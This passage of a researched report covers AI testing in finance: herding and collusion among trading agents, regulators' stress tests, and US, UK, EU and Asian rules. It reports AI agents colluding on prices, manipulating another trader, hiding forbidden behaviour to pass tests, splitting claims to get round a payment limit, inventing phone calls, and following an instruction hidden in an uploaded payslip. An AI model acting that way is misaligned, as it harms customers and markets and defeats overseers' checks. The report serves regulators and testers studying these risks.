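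The original participants were finance professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the comparison:

| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their private signal | 61–97% of the time | 46–51% of the time |
| Decisions that were part of a cascade | 0–9% | about 20% |

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI-powered investment advice could mean fewer bubbles. Their experiment is good evidence against the fear that language models will copy each other more than people do. But it gives each trader a separate signal. Forty copies of one model reading the same news report have almost the same signal, so they could all sell without any of them looking at what the others did.

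Apte's *Do LLM trading agents herd?* (2026) points to that second danger. According to Wang and Saxena, agents that shared a prompt in the paper's stress test of a simulated market concentrated on the same actions. The two findings are compatible, since agents can act alike without copying each other. The difference affects which remedy a regulator should choose, because hiding other traders' orders from an agent would reduce copying but would not address the effect of a shared prompt.

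*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found human-like biases in language models that traded in a simulated market, and showed that changing their instructions could steady prices. The paper suggests that regulators could build safeguards into agents' prompts. That might backfire if every firm used the same wording, because the safeguard would itself be a shared prompt. A regulator should test such a prompt on a whole market of agents before requiring it.

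The largest gap in the evidence is how AI agents behave in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no experiment has tested whether they rely more on what others are doing when markets are under stress. The cascade rates above come from a laboratory exercise under calm conditions, so a bank or regulator should be wary of applying them to a crash.

### Can trading agents learn to collude?

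Traders collude when they hold back from competing to keep profits high. Software can learn to do this without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple pricing programs compete repeatedly and learn by trial and error. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This punishment for undercutting distinguishes collusion from a failure to learn to compete.

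Dou, Goldstein and Ji found similar behavior among trading programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Some of their simulated speculators learned to hold back, and to punish a rival by trading aggressively when the price suggested that it had stopped holding back. In noisier markets, the programs held back without the threat of punishment, because each had lost money by chance when it traded aggressively and then stopped doing so. Both behaviors kept profits above the competitive level and made prices less informative.

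Language models can collude when asked only to maximise profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms, and prices rose above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it also pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, and a compliance officer would probably have approved either one. *Agentic Trading* (2026) therefore treats tacit collusion between trading agents as a plausible risk, although a shop-like pricing game is very different from a real exchange.

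Agents can also profit by misleading each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a trading program that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social network. The program learned to manipulate another trader whose trades followed the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

A firm could run a small version of the price-cut test with two copies of its own agent. Suppose the copies are market-making agents, and both settle on a 4p difference between their buying and selling prices, where competition should bring it down to 2p. Testers force one copy to quote a 2p difference for ten rounds and see whether the other retaliates. But the agent's real rivals belong to other firms, and only someone with access to several firms' agents can check whether it behaves differently with them.

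Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), took these worries further in a May 2024 speech called *Monsters in the deep?* He described two dangers of "deep trading agents", which are trading programs built on large neural networks that learn their own strategies. Such agents could make markets brittle, because they might trade alike and react badly to events unlike those in their training. They might also discover that crises are profitable, and learn to amplify a shock instead of trading against it. The owner of an agent that had learned this would consider it a success, at least until it helped to cause a crisis.

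Hall wanted firms to test these agents extensively before using them, monitor them closely and tightly control their risks. Hall also wanted firms to train the agents to respect market rules as well as make money, and wanted stress tests to examine how the agents react as well as whether the firm would survive. The stress-test proposal is the most useful for a many-firm test, because a regulator that knew how each large agent responds to a 5% fall could begin to estimate what they would do together. But a learning agent's reactions can change after the test, and an agent that has learned to hide forbidden behavior might pass.

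### The Treasury Committee and the Bank of England

In its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and said that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would put the services they sell to the financial sector under the regulators' direct oversight.

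Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April, and the lawmakers published the letter two weeks later. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the charge of waiting to see but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for AI. The letter described three pieces of work:

- The Bank was working through a range of ways in which AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. The results would feed into its wider stress tests.
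- It was adding AI scenarios to tests of how the financial sector copes with cyberattacks and breakdowns.
- With authorities abroad, it was developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse. These might also explore how to write public policy aims into the agents' goals.

Breeden said that the Treasury was still gathering evidence on critical third parties and had not yet designated any. In the letter, the Bank said it was not moving faster because financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. It added that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

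The Bank was doing more than waiting, but it did not promise the test that the Committee had asked for. The Committee's stated purpose was to prepare banks for an AI-driven crash. A simulation by researchers can show when typical agents herd, but it does not prepare any particular bank for a crash. However, there would have been few trading agents to test if the Bank had made a test compulsory in spring 2026. Even in the autumn survey, few UK firms used agents to execute trades or expected to soon. The Bank's order of work is reasonable provided that the methods are ready before agents are widely used.

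In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts agents built on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The partners plan to compare these agents with traders that follow fixed rules, look for what makes the agents' behavior correlated, see whether they amplify stress, and test ways to change how they act. If the project uses standard models with simple instructions, it won't show how a bank's own agent, with its own tools and limits, would behave.

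The Bank could run a test closer to the Committee's demand as a system-wide exploratory scenario, a type of exercise that follows a shock through many kinds of firm at once. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next round, but the Bank had not decided. The current round covers private markets and includes a fall in the value of AI companies, so it tests whether investors could survive an AI slump, but not what happens when AI does the trading.

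### Attackers who use AI

The most advanced plans for many-firm tests concern criminals and hostile states that use AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) said that rapid progress in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had significantly raised the risk from cyberattacks. In one challenge set by the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to work out how a piece of software functioned, which took a human expert about 12 hours. The Institute also tested models on simulated company networks, but nobody was defending them, so the results don't show that the models could break into a well-guarded bank. The Bank warned firms not to count on that limit lasting. It also noted evidence that openly available models may be only four to eight months behind the leading ones.

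The report sketched three ways this could go:

| Scenario | Attackers and defenders | Main danger to the financial system |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Attackers gain little, and firms fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant repairs cause outages, and firms come to depend on a few AI companies |
| Middle | Large firms keep up, but some smaller firms and suppliers do not | An attack on a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once |
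| Worst | Powerful models spread quickly and firms adapt too slowly | Attacks disrupt payments, trading and settlement across the system |

Even in the best case, repairs can break things. If one software fix in 100 causes an outage, a bank that makes 50 fixes a month would expect an outage every two months, while one that makes 500 would expect five a month. Firms that share a supplier might also install the same faulty fix on the same day.

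Defenders with early access to restricted models have already found many flaws. According to the Bank's report, by 22 May Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which banks use widely, and had reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its usual number.

The large US banks that tried Mythos on their own systems in April were using it for the same purpose. Once the model finds a flaw, staff have to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, write or obtain a fix, test the fix and install it without interrupting payments. If a bank's model finds 300 real flaws a month and its staff can fix 200, the bank will have 1,200 known but unrepaired flaws after a year. A list of them would be very useful to a thief, so the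 bank has to guard its test results.

Banks that learn to do this well can save others time by sharing what they learn. The Bank of England set up a forum for this in July 2026, described in its *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026). The members are the systemically important banks and market infrastructure companies in UK-headquartered groups, along with the FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. They share what they have learned from using frontier AI for defence. The forum also publishes general findings, including an article on how to build a harness that keeps such a model under control while it looks for flaws. These findings are valuable to smaller firms, which are outside the forum and often have fewer security staff and rely more on suppliers.

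Firms expect the threat to grow. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms thought that the cyber capabilities of frontier AI would have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The figure appears in Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), which also sets out the testing plans in the Bank's November Financial Stability Report:

| Exercise | When | What it examines |
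|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation by the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group | October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Exercise for financial authorities | December 2026 | How they would coordinate their responses to several frontier AI incidents at once |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) | 2027 | How firms and the wider sector would cope with disruption involving frontier AI and restore their services |

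The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of realistic attacks on individual firms, in which testers imitate the methods of known attackers. CBEST can show that an attacker with a frontier model could get into a particular bank, but CORST is needed to test whether the sector could cope if attackers got into ten banks and a payments company in the same afternoon.

For example, 30 banks may each have a contract with the same security company, which promises to send a recovery team within four hours. If the company has only six teams, testing one bank at a time would find nothing wrong, but a joint test would show that 24 banks would be left waiting. The organisers could find this particular problem before the exercise by asking every bank whom it would call and counting how many banks name each company.

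The 2027 test will examine the use of AI to attack financial firms. It is not designed to show what would happen if the firms' own trading agents all sold at once. To test that, the Bank would have to choose AI for its next system-wide scenario, and firms would have to reveal enough about their agents for the Bank to model how the agents react.

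## What AI testing do financial regulators require or offer?

As of late 2026, regulators in the US and UK mostly leave banks to decide how to test an AI agent. The EU has more binding rules, but each covers a particular use or danger, such as credit scoring, cyberattacks or overloaded trading systems. None of the three requires a bank to find out the most its own AI system can do.

A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a binding rule. Guidance describes what supervisors regard as good practice, and a bank that ignores it may have to explain why to its examiners. Voluntary schemes offer firms advice or a place to test their AI systems, usually to a few firms at a time.

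### The US guidance of 2011

For 15 years, large US banks checked their models under guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The Federal Reserve's text defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Credit scores and forecasts of loan losses in capital stress tests both fit that definition.

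The FDIC (2024) version divides a model into input, processing and reporting components. For a credit score, validators could check whether the applicants' incomes were right, whether the formula made sense, and whether the loan officer reading the score would understand it.

Under the guidance, validators reviewed the theory and data behind a model, monitored it in use, and compared its estimates with what later happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of loans would default and 3.5% did, they had to find out why. Banks were also supposed to test their models outside ordinary conditions and identify where the models became unreliable, which is a modest form of stress test.

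The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch date, and has no influence if developers can ignore their reports.

The document had more force than the word "guidance" suggests. According to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, examiners could criticise a bank for weak validation, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

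### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued a looser version. Banks should still generally validate a model before first use, though they can make exceptions for urgent business needs if they add other controls. They should also validate models they buy from vendors, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

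But the new guidance covers less. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the word "model" to complex quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative and agentic AI because they consider both novel and changing fast. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a conventional neural network that a bank uses to score loan applications.

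If the bank with the hypothetical dispute agent were American, the guidance would not cover the agent, because it is agentic AI, or the ledger's limit on credits, because it is a fixed rule. The claim-splitting came from the interaction between the two, so a model validation team could follow the guidance fully and never examine it.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. The OCC states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not, which leaves examiners a little more room. The accounting firm KPMG points out that the agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe or unsound practices.

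For the dispute agent, ordinary consumer law would therefore matter more than the guidance. US rules set deadlines for banks to investigate disputed card payments and require them to correct errors they confirm. A bank whose agent wrongly closes valid claims may break those rules even if it tested the agent thoroughly. The law penalizes the outcome but doesn't help the bank decide what to test beforehand.

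American Banker's columnist thinks the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but wrong to put nothing in its place. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its AI, and the bank now has to work out for itself what a good answer is. The agencies' choice has a reasonable defence, because a detailed testing standard written in early 2025 would have barely covered AI agents that move money. But the agencies could have kept the principle of effective challenge for language models without prescribing any particular test, since that principle does not depend on the technology.

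In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Such a request creates no duties, but agencies often issue one before writing rules.

### What US examiners have been asking

Examiners did not wait for new guidance. By June 2026, AI came up in every bank examination, according to one of the sources in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story. The OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also wanted to know:

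- whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits
- whether the bank had a kill switch, and who had the authority to use it
- whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards
- how the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach

The question about inferring data is the closest of these to a capability test. A bank can list the databases its agent is allowed to open, but it can't tell from that list what the agent could infer by combining them. For example, an agent that sees only payment dates and merchants' names might correctly guess that a customer is having cancer treatment. To answer the examiner properly, the bank would have to ask the agent to make such guesses and then check whether they're right.

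Anand and colleagues reported that by October the questions also covered Chinese-developed models and AI agents in cyber defence. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for their examiners.

The accounts of federal examiners' questions come from unnamed people describing private meetings, so they are a guide to what worries examiners, not a checklist. They also don't show that any examiner has asked to see red-team results.

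In May, an OCC report described banks' approach to generative and agentic AI as "measured" and said banks might consider using it for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC report also listed validation as an unsolved problem because the industry's methods were still developing.

### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

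On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence" (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The name is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order, now uses it for what the government used to call artificial intelligence. It therefore covers customer-service chatbots as well as any future system that outperforms people.

The framework (OCC, 2026) is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Testing is one of its 16 components. Its central idea is that a bank's controls could grow stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow worse. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

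*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the framework's components. Before launch and after a material change, a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, which data it can use and which actions it can take. The rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For riskier systems, the bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it.

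Nearly every sentence of this kind uses "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. A bank can still use it to anticipate what an examiner is likely to raise. For instance, the dispute agent's bank would have to consider which actions the agent can take, and a careful examiner might notice that it can open new cases.

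An examiner who finds a gap in a bank's AI testing may struggle to act on it. The OCC and FDIC have adopted standards that focus supervisory warnings on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Under that distinction, a missing test report looks like a documentation problem until the system loses money. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the regulators to scrap these limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Tests can find faults such as a propensity to invent phone calls or split claims while the losses are still small, although the regulators' approach does spare banks unnecessary paperwork.

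### Britain's model risk principles

The UK has kept a fuller set of expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has applied five model risk principles since May 2024. Under them, a bank should:

1. identify its models and rank them by importance and complexity
2. make its board and a named senior manager responsible for model risk
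3. develop, test and use models to a consistent standard
4. have independent people validate them
5. limit or adjust models that have known weaknesses

The principles apply to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They do not cover insurers or smaller banks without that permission.

The PRA's definition of a model is broader than the American one because it includes systems with qualitative outputs. A language model that sorts disputes into categories could therefore meet the definition, and the bank would have to decide whether to treat the dispute agent as a model. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying similar controls to complex rule-based systems that strongly affect business decisions, though a single £250 limit is probably too simple to qualify.

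Under the PRA's principles, developers should test a model on past data from varied conditions and on plausible future scenarios. They should also change its inputs to find the limits within which it performs acceptably. For a mortgage model, that could mean raising the unemployment rate step by step until the predictions become too poor to use. It is harder to know which inputs to change for an agent that reads letters. A bank could vary how long a customer argues, how many currencies a claim involves or how close the deadline is, but the principles do not list such inputs.

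These are expectations, not rules, so a bank is not automatically fined for missing one. The PRA can still make the bank fix the problem, pay for an independent review or hold more capital. That gives British validators more leverage than their American counterparts now have, at least in banks the principles cover.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA has chosen to rely on existing rules, such as the requirement that firms seek good outcomes for retail customers, instead of writing new ones for AI. The main testing support it offers is AI Live Testing, which is voluntary. The FCA and its technical partner Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, help each participating firm decide how to evaluate its system, monitor it in live use and manage the risks.

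According to the FCA, respondents to the original proposal wanted help with more specific questions, including whether 90% accuracy is good enough or a use needs 95%, whether an AI system should match people or do much better, and whether laboratory results hold up with real customers. A small number wanted the FCA to simulate how a model performs in a crisis, such as a volatile market. The FCA said it would consider the suggestions.

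There have been two groups of firms:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
| Examples of uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling | Agentic payments, investment support, credit score insights, anti-money-laundering checks |
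| Start of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |

Complaints handling and agentic payments are the nearest matches to the dispute agent. The second group's tests finish at the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026). It also promised a report on good and poor practice in financial AI for later in 2026, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

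The scheme's main weakness as a source of evidence is that its participants are few and self-selected. The 15 places went to 14 firms, since Scottish Widows was in both groups, and the FCA regulates tens of thousands. Firms apply for a place, so those with weak testing or something to hide are unlikely to take part. The evaluation will be most useful if it describes what went wrong, because other banks would learn much less about what to test from a collection of successes. Some respondents wanted a safe harbour, under which firms that disclosed failures would get some regulatory comfort, while others repeatedly asked the FCA to publicise success stories.

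The FCA's ordinary rules still apply to firms that take part. If a system harms customers during a live test, the firm must put things right, and its senior managers remain accountable. Respondents also warned that firms using a third party's model face regulatory risk if the FCA later decides they did too little to evaluate it. A British bank can therefore face consequences for inadequate testing without having been told how much testing is enough.

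### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats two financial uses as high-risk. One is assessing people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, with an exception for systems that detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list does not include motor insurance, home insurance or card disputes.

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that firms would test against were not ready.

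The provider, which may be the bank if it builds its own system, is responsible for most of the testing. It must test the system before release, using measures and thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. For example, a bank might decide that its credit model must rank a borrower who repays above one who defaults in at least 80% of pairs overall, and in at least 75% for every age group. If the model reaches 81% overall but only 70% for applicants under 25, the bank can't lower the 75% threshold so that the model passes.

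The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and make the system resistant to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to fool it. These duties require more than an accuracy test. A credit applicant could hide an instruction in an uploaded payslip, as the dishonest hotel did in its booking confirmation, so the provider of a system that reads payslips should test for that.

For credit and insurance systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system. Before first use, it must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. Authorities can order corrections, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

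A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, including those that banks rent. Companies that make the most capable ones must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, carry out adversarial tests and reduce any risks that could spread widely through society. These duties have applied since August 2025 and require testers to look for dangerous capabilities. But providers test the model before a bank gives it a refund tool and access to customers' accounts, and a bank can't assume that the provider will share the detailed results.

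### Tests by simulated attackers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, covers financial firms' ability to withstand cyberattacks and technical failures. It applies to AI systems in the same way as any other technology a firm depends on. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year.

Supervisors also require some firms, generally the larger and more interconnected ones, to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminals or hostile states might attack the firm, and how. A red team then imitates those attackers for at least 12 weeks, while only a small group inside the firm knows about the exercise. Afterwards, the firm's defenders review the attack with the red team, and the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses found.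 Large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must hire outside testers, while some other firms can use their own staff for some of the tests.

The red team attacks live systems, although the usual advice is to run harsh tests on a copy. DORA allows some risk to real services because testing a copy can't show whether the night shift notices an intruder or whether staff know whom to call. The small group that knows about the test can stop it if it threatens those services.

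A red team could attack the dispute agent if the agent supports an important function. It might upload a forged document that persuades the agent to reveal card details, then use those details to get further into the bank's systems. But the testers would probably not test claim-splitting, because it needs no break-in. National supervisors can issue orders and penalties to firms that fail to carry out the tests or fix the problems found. A successful attack during the test is not an offence, which is sensible because punishing it would give firms a reason to hire weak attackers.

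### Twice the recent peak

The EU's oldest relevant rule is for algorithmic trading. It covers software that decides matters such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement, so a language model that trades would count. Once a year, investment firms must check that their trading systems and controls can withstand heavy traffic and market stress. The rule specifies two tests:

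- a message test at twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months
- a trading test at twice the highest volume it traded in the previous six months

If a firm's peak was 3 million messages, it has to test its system at 6 million without affecting the live market. The firm's own staff can run the tests, but its risk managers must write a validation report, internal auditors must review it and senior managers must approve it. Supervisors can ask to see the records and can penalise a firm that breaks the rule.

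The doubling requirement is easier to check than vaguer duties, but it tests only whether the system can keep up. A trading agent that treats false news as true could pass, and so could TradeTrap's short-selling agent, whose tool misreported its holdings.

Other parts of the same rule would do more to catch such faults, and Knight Capital lacked several of the controls they require. A firm has to test a new algorithm away from the live market to make sure it won't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. It must then launch the algorithm with limits on its orders and positions. The firm also needs a way to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. It has to compare its trading records with those of brokers and exchanges.

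### Singapore, Hong Kong and US insurance

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover all the financial institutions it regulates and include generative AI and agents, a much broader scope than the US guidance. A firm would list its AI uses and rate each one by possible impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. It would then test and monitor the riskier uses more thoroughly. Guidelines of this kind aren't legally binding, but the authority can consider poor compliance when it judges how risky a firm is.

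In 2025, the government-backed AI Verify Foundation also ran an assurance pilot in Singapore that paired 17 organisations using generative AI, in finance and other industries, with 16 specialist testing companies. Participants found that they often had to create suitable test data themselves, and that it helped to check intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Checking intermediate steps is useful for the dispute agent, because a tester who sees only the right decision could miss that the agent invented a phone call to reach it.

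The Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened a sandbox for generative AI in 2024. Banks get computing power, technical help and feedback from the supervisor while they try out new uses. The first group had 10 banks and 15 uses, and the second had 20 banks and 27 uses, some of which involved one AI system checking another. A failure in the sandbox does a bank little harm, so the sandbox suits difficult tests, though each bank mostly decides how difficult to make them.

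In the US, states regulate insurance. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, has written an evaluation tool that about a dozen states began to pilot in 2026. It is a set of questionnaires about how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, how its high-risk systems work and what data they use. Examiners can ask for evidence of testing but don't run tests themselves. If the answers are poor, a state can investigate further under its existing insurance laws, such as those against unfair discrimination.

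The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, is working on sound practices for firms that adopt AI. Its recommendations aren't binding, but national regulators often copy them. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the FSB and the Bank of England have suggested that keeping someone accountable for the whole system matters more than putting a person in the loop. They have a point, since a clerk who has to approve 300 of an AI agent's decisions a day may soon stop reading them. An accountable manager would have a reason to find out how many wrong decisions the clerk approves.

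### Which of these ask what a system can do?

Most of these rules and schemes start with a use of AI that the firm has already chosen, and they differ in how far they extend testing beyond that use.

| Rule or scheme | Force | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (2026) | Guidance without enforceable standards | Is a conventional model sound for its stated use? |
| OCC framework | Advice to examiners | How serious would failure or misuse be, and do the controls match? |
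| PRA principles | Supervisory expectations | Is the model sound for its use, and where does it stop working? |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Voluntary | Is the planned use ready for real customers? |
| AI Act: credit and insurance | Binding from December 2027 | Does the system do its job, even under attack or foreseeable misuse? |
| AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Binding on the models' makers | What dangerous things can the model do? |
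| DORA's threat-led tests | Binding on selected firms | What could a skilled attacker do to the firm? |
| EU algorithmic trading rule | Binding | Do the trading system and its controls hold up under stress? |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Guidance | Does the firm test each use in proportion to its risk? |
| Hong Kong's sandbox | Voluntary | Does a new use work safely enough to develop further? |
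| US insurance evaluation tool | Questions from state examiners | Does the insurer know and govern the AI it uses? |

Only the AI Act's rule for general-purpose models directly requires measuring what a model can do, and it applies to the company that makes the model. DORA comes closest to requiring this for a bank's own systems, but its tests cover what an intruder could do with those systems, and an AI agent can cause harm without an intruder.

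The dispute agent could match expert staff in validation, survive a simulated cyberattack and satisfy an examiner that it has a kill switch, and still split claims to get around its payment limit. The OCC's framework and the PRA's principles both give a supervisor grounds to ask about such behavior, but neither requires the bank to look for it.

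## What would a structured testing regime for financial AI look like?

A structured testing regime would sort AI systems by the harm they could do, test the riskier ones harder, and decide in advance what happens when one fails. Finance already has a long-running regime of this kind, the capital stress test. It tests balance sheets, but its designers faced many of the same questions, and some of their answers look worse now than they did at the time.

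### How capital stress tests began

In early 2009, investors could not tell how much US banks stood to lose on mortgages, so they assumed the worst. The authorities tested 19 of the largest institutions against the same hypothetical recession and published each one's result. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) reports that ten needed more capital, $75 billion in total, and that nine of the ten raised private funding within six months. Barr worked at the Treasury during the test and later led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve.

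The supervisors could be tough because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that fell short and could not raise money elsewhere. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for a Microsoft project on AI testing, Columbia University law professor Kathryn Judge calls this backstop critical to the test's credibility, because supervisors hesitate to reveal problems they can't contain.

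Europe's first bank stress test, in 2010, covered 91 banks in 20 countries, and markets barely reacted to the results. Judge (2020) points out in *Stress Testing During Times of War* that investors were probably right to ignore the results, because several banks that passed later got into trouble. Judge also notes that investors in 2009 already had a good idea which US banks were weak. The US test that year was useful because it showed how weak they were.

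The US test then became annual, and the Federal Reserve now uses its own models to calculate losses from data the banks supply. Banks also run their own versions, which show supervisors how well each bank understands its risks. Until 2020 the Fed could block a bank's dividends for poor planning, even if its numbers were good. Since then, the projected fall in a bank's capital has been part of the formula for how much capital it must hold. Banks had asked for more predictability, but Barr thinks the change left supervisors less room to respond to what is unusual about a bank.

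### Why does every bank pass?

All 32 banks passed the Fed's annual stress test in June 2026. The scenario had unemployment reaching 10%, house prices falling 30% and shares falling 58%. The banks would have lost $708 billion, but their combined capital ratio would have fallen only from 12.8% to 11.2%, far above the 4.5% legal minimum that applies before extra buffers (Sweet, 2026, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual*). This was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Vigna (2026) asks in *Stress testing the stress tests* whether the tests are severe enough. The campaign group Better Markets had already warned in *Stressless "Stress" Tests for Wall Street's Banks Endanger Main Street Families* (2024) that weak tests give false comfort.

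The banks may pass because the tests worked. Large banks' capital ratios have risen from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the crisis, and Barr partly credits the tests. Even among banks that pass, those whose capital falls further in the test must hold more of it. This was less true than usual in 2026, because the Fed left the capital buffers unchanged while it considered redesigning the test. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* adds that preparing for a severe shared scenario can reveal weaknesses that everyday risk management overlooks.

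These replies explain why a 100% pass rate need not be alarming, but they don't address the complaint that the test has become predictable. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* cites a 2017 government working paper that compared banks' loan losses in the Fed's "adverse" and "severely adverse" scenarios. The two sets of losses had a nearly perfect linear relationship, so the second scenario added little information. Testers who write ten variants of one card dispute likewise learn little more than they would from one.

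Banks can also prepare for a predictable test without becoming safer. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap short-term insurance against a deep recession much like the one in the test. Barr says this cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but the cover would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. According to Central Banking's *Stress tests*, a European Central Bank study found that lower-ranked lenders moved risky assets ahead of the 2021 and 2023 tests. The forum post *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* concludes that banks haven't substantially gamed the system. That may be true of the regime as a whole, since supervisors eventually dealt with the recession insurance, but doing so depended on their noticing it.

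Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, warned in 2019 that if stress tests do not evolve, they "risk becoming a compliance exercise, breeding complacency" (quoted in Tarullo, 2024).

### What carries over to AI

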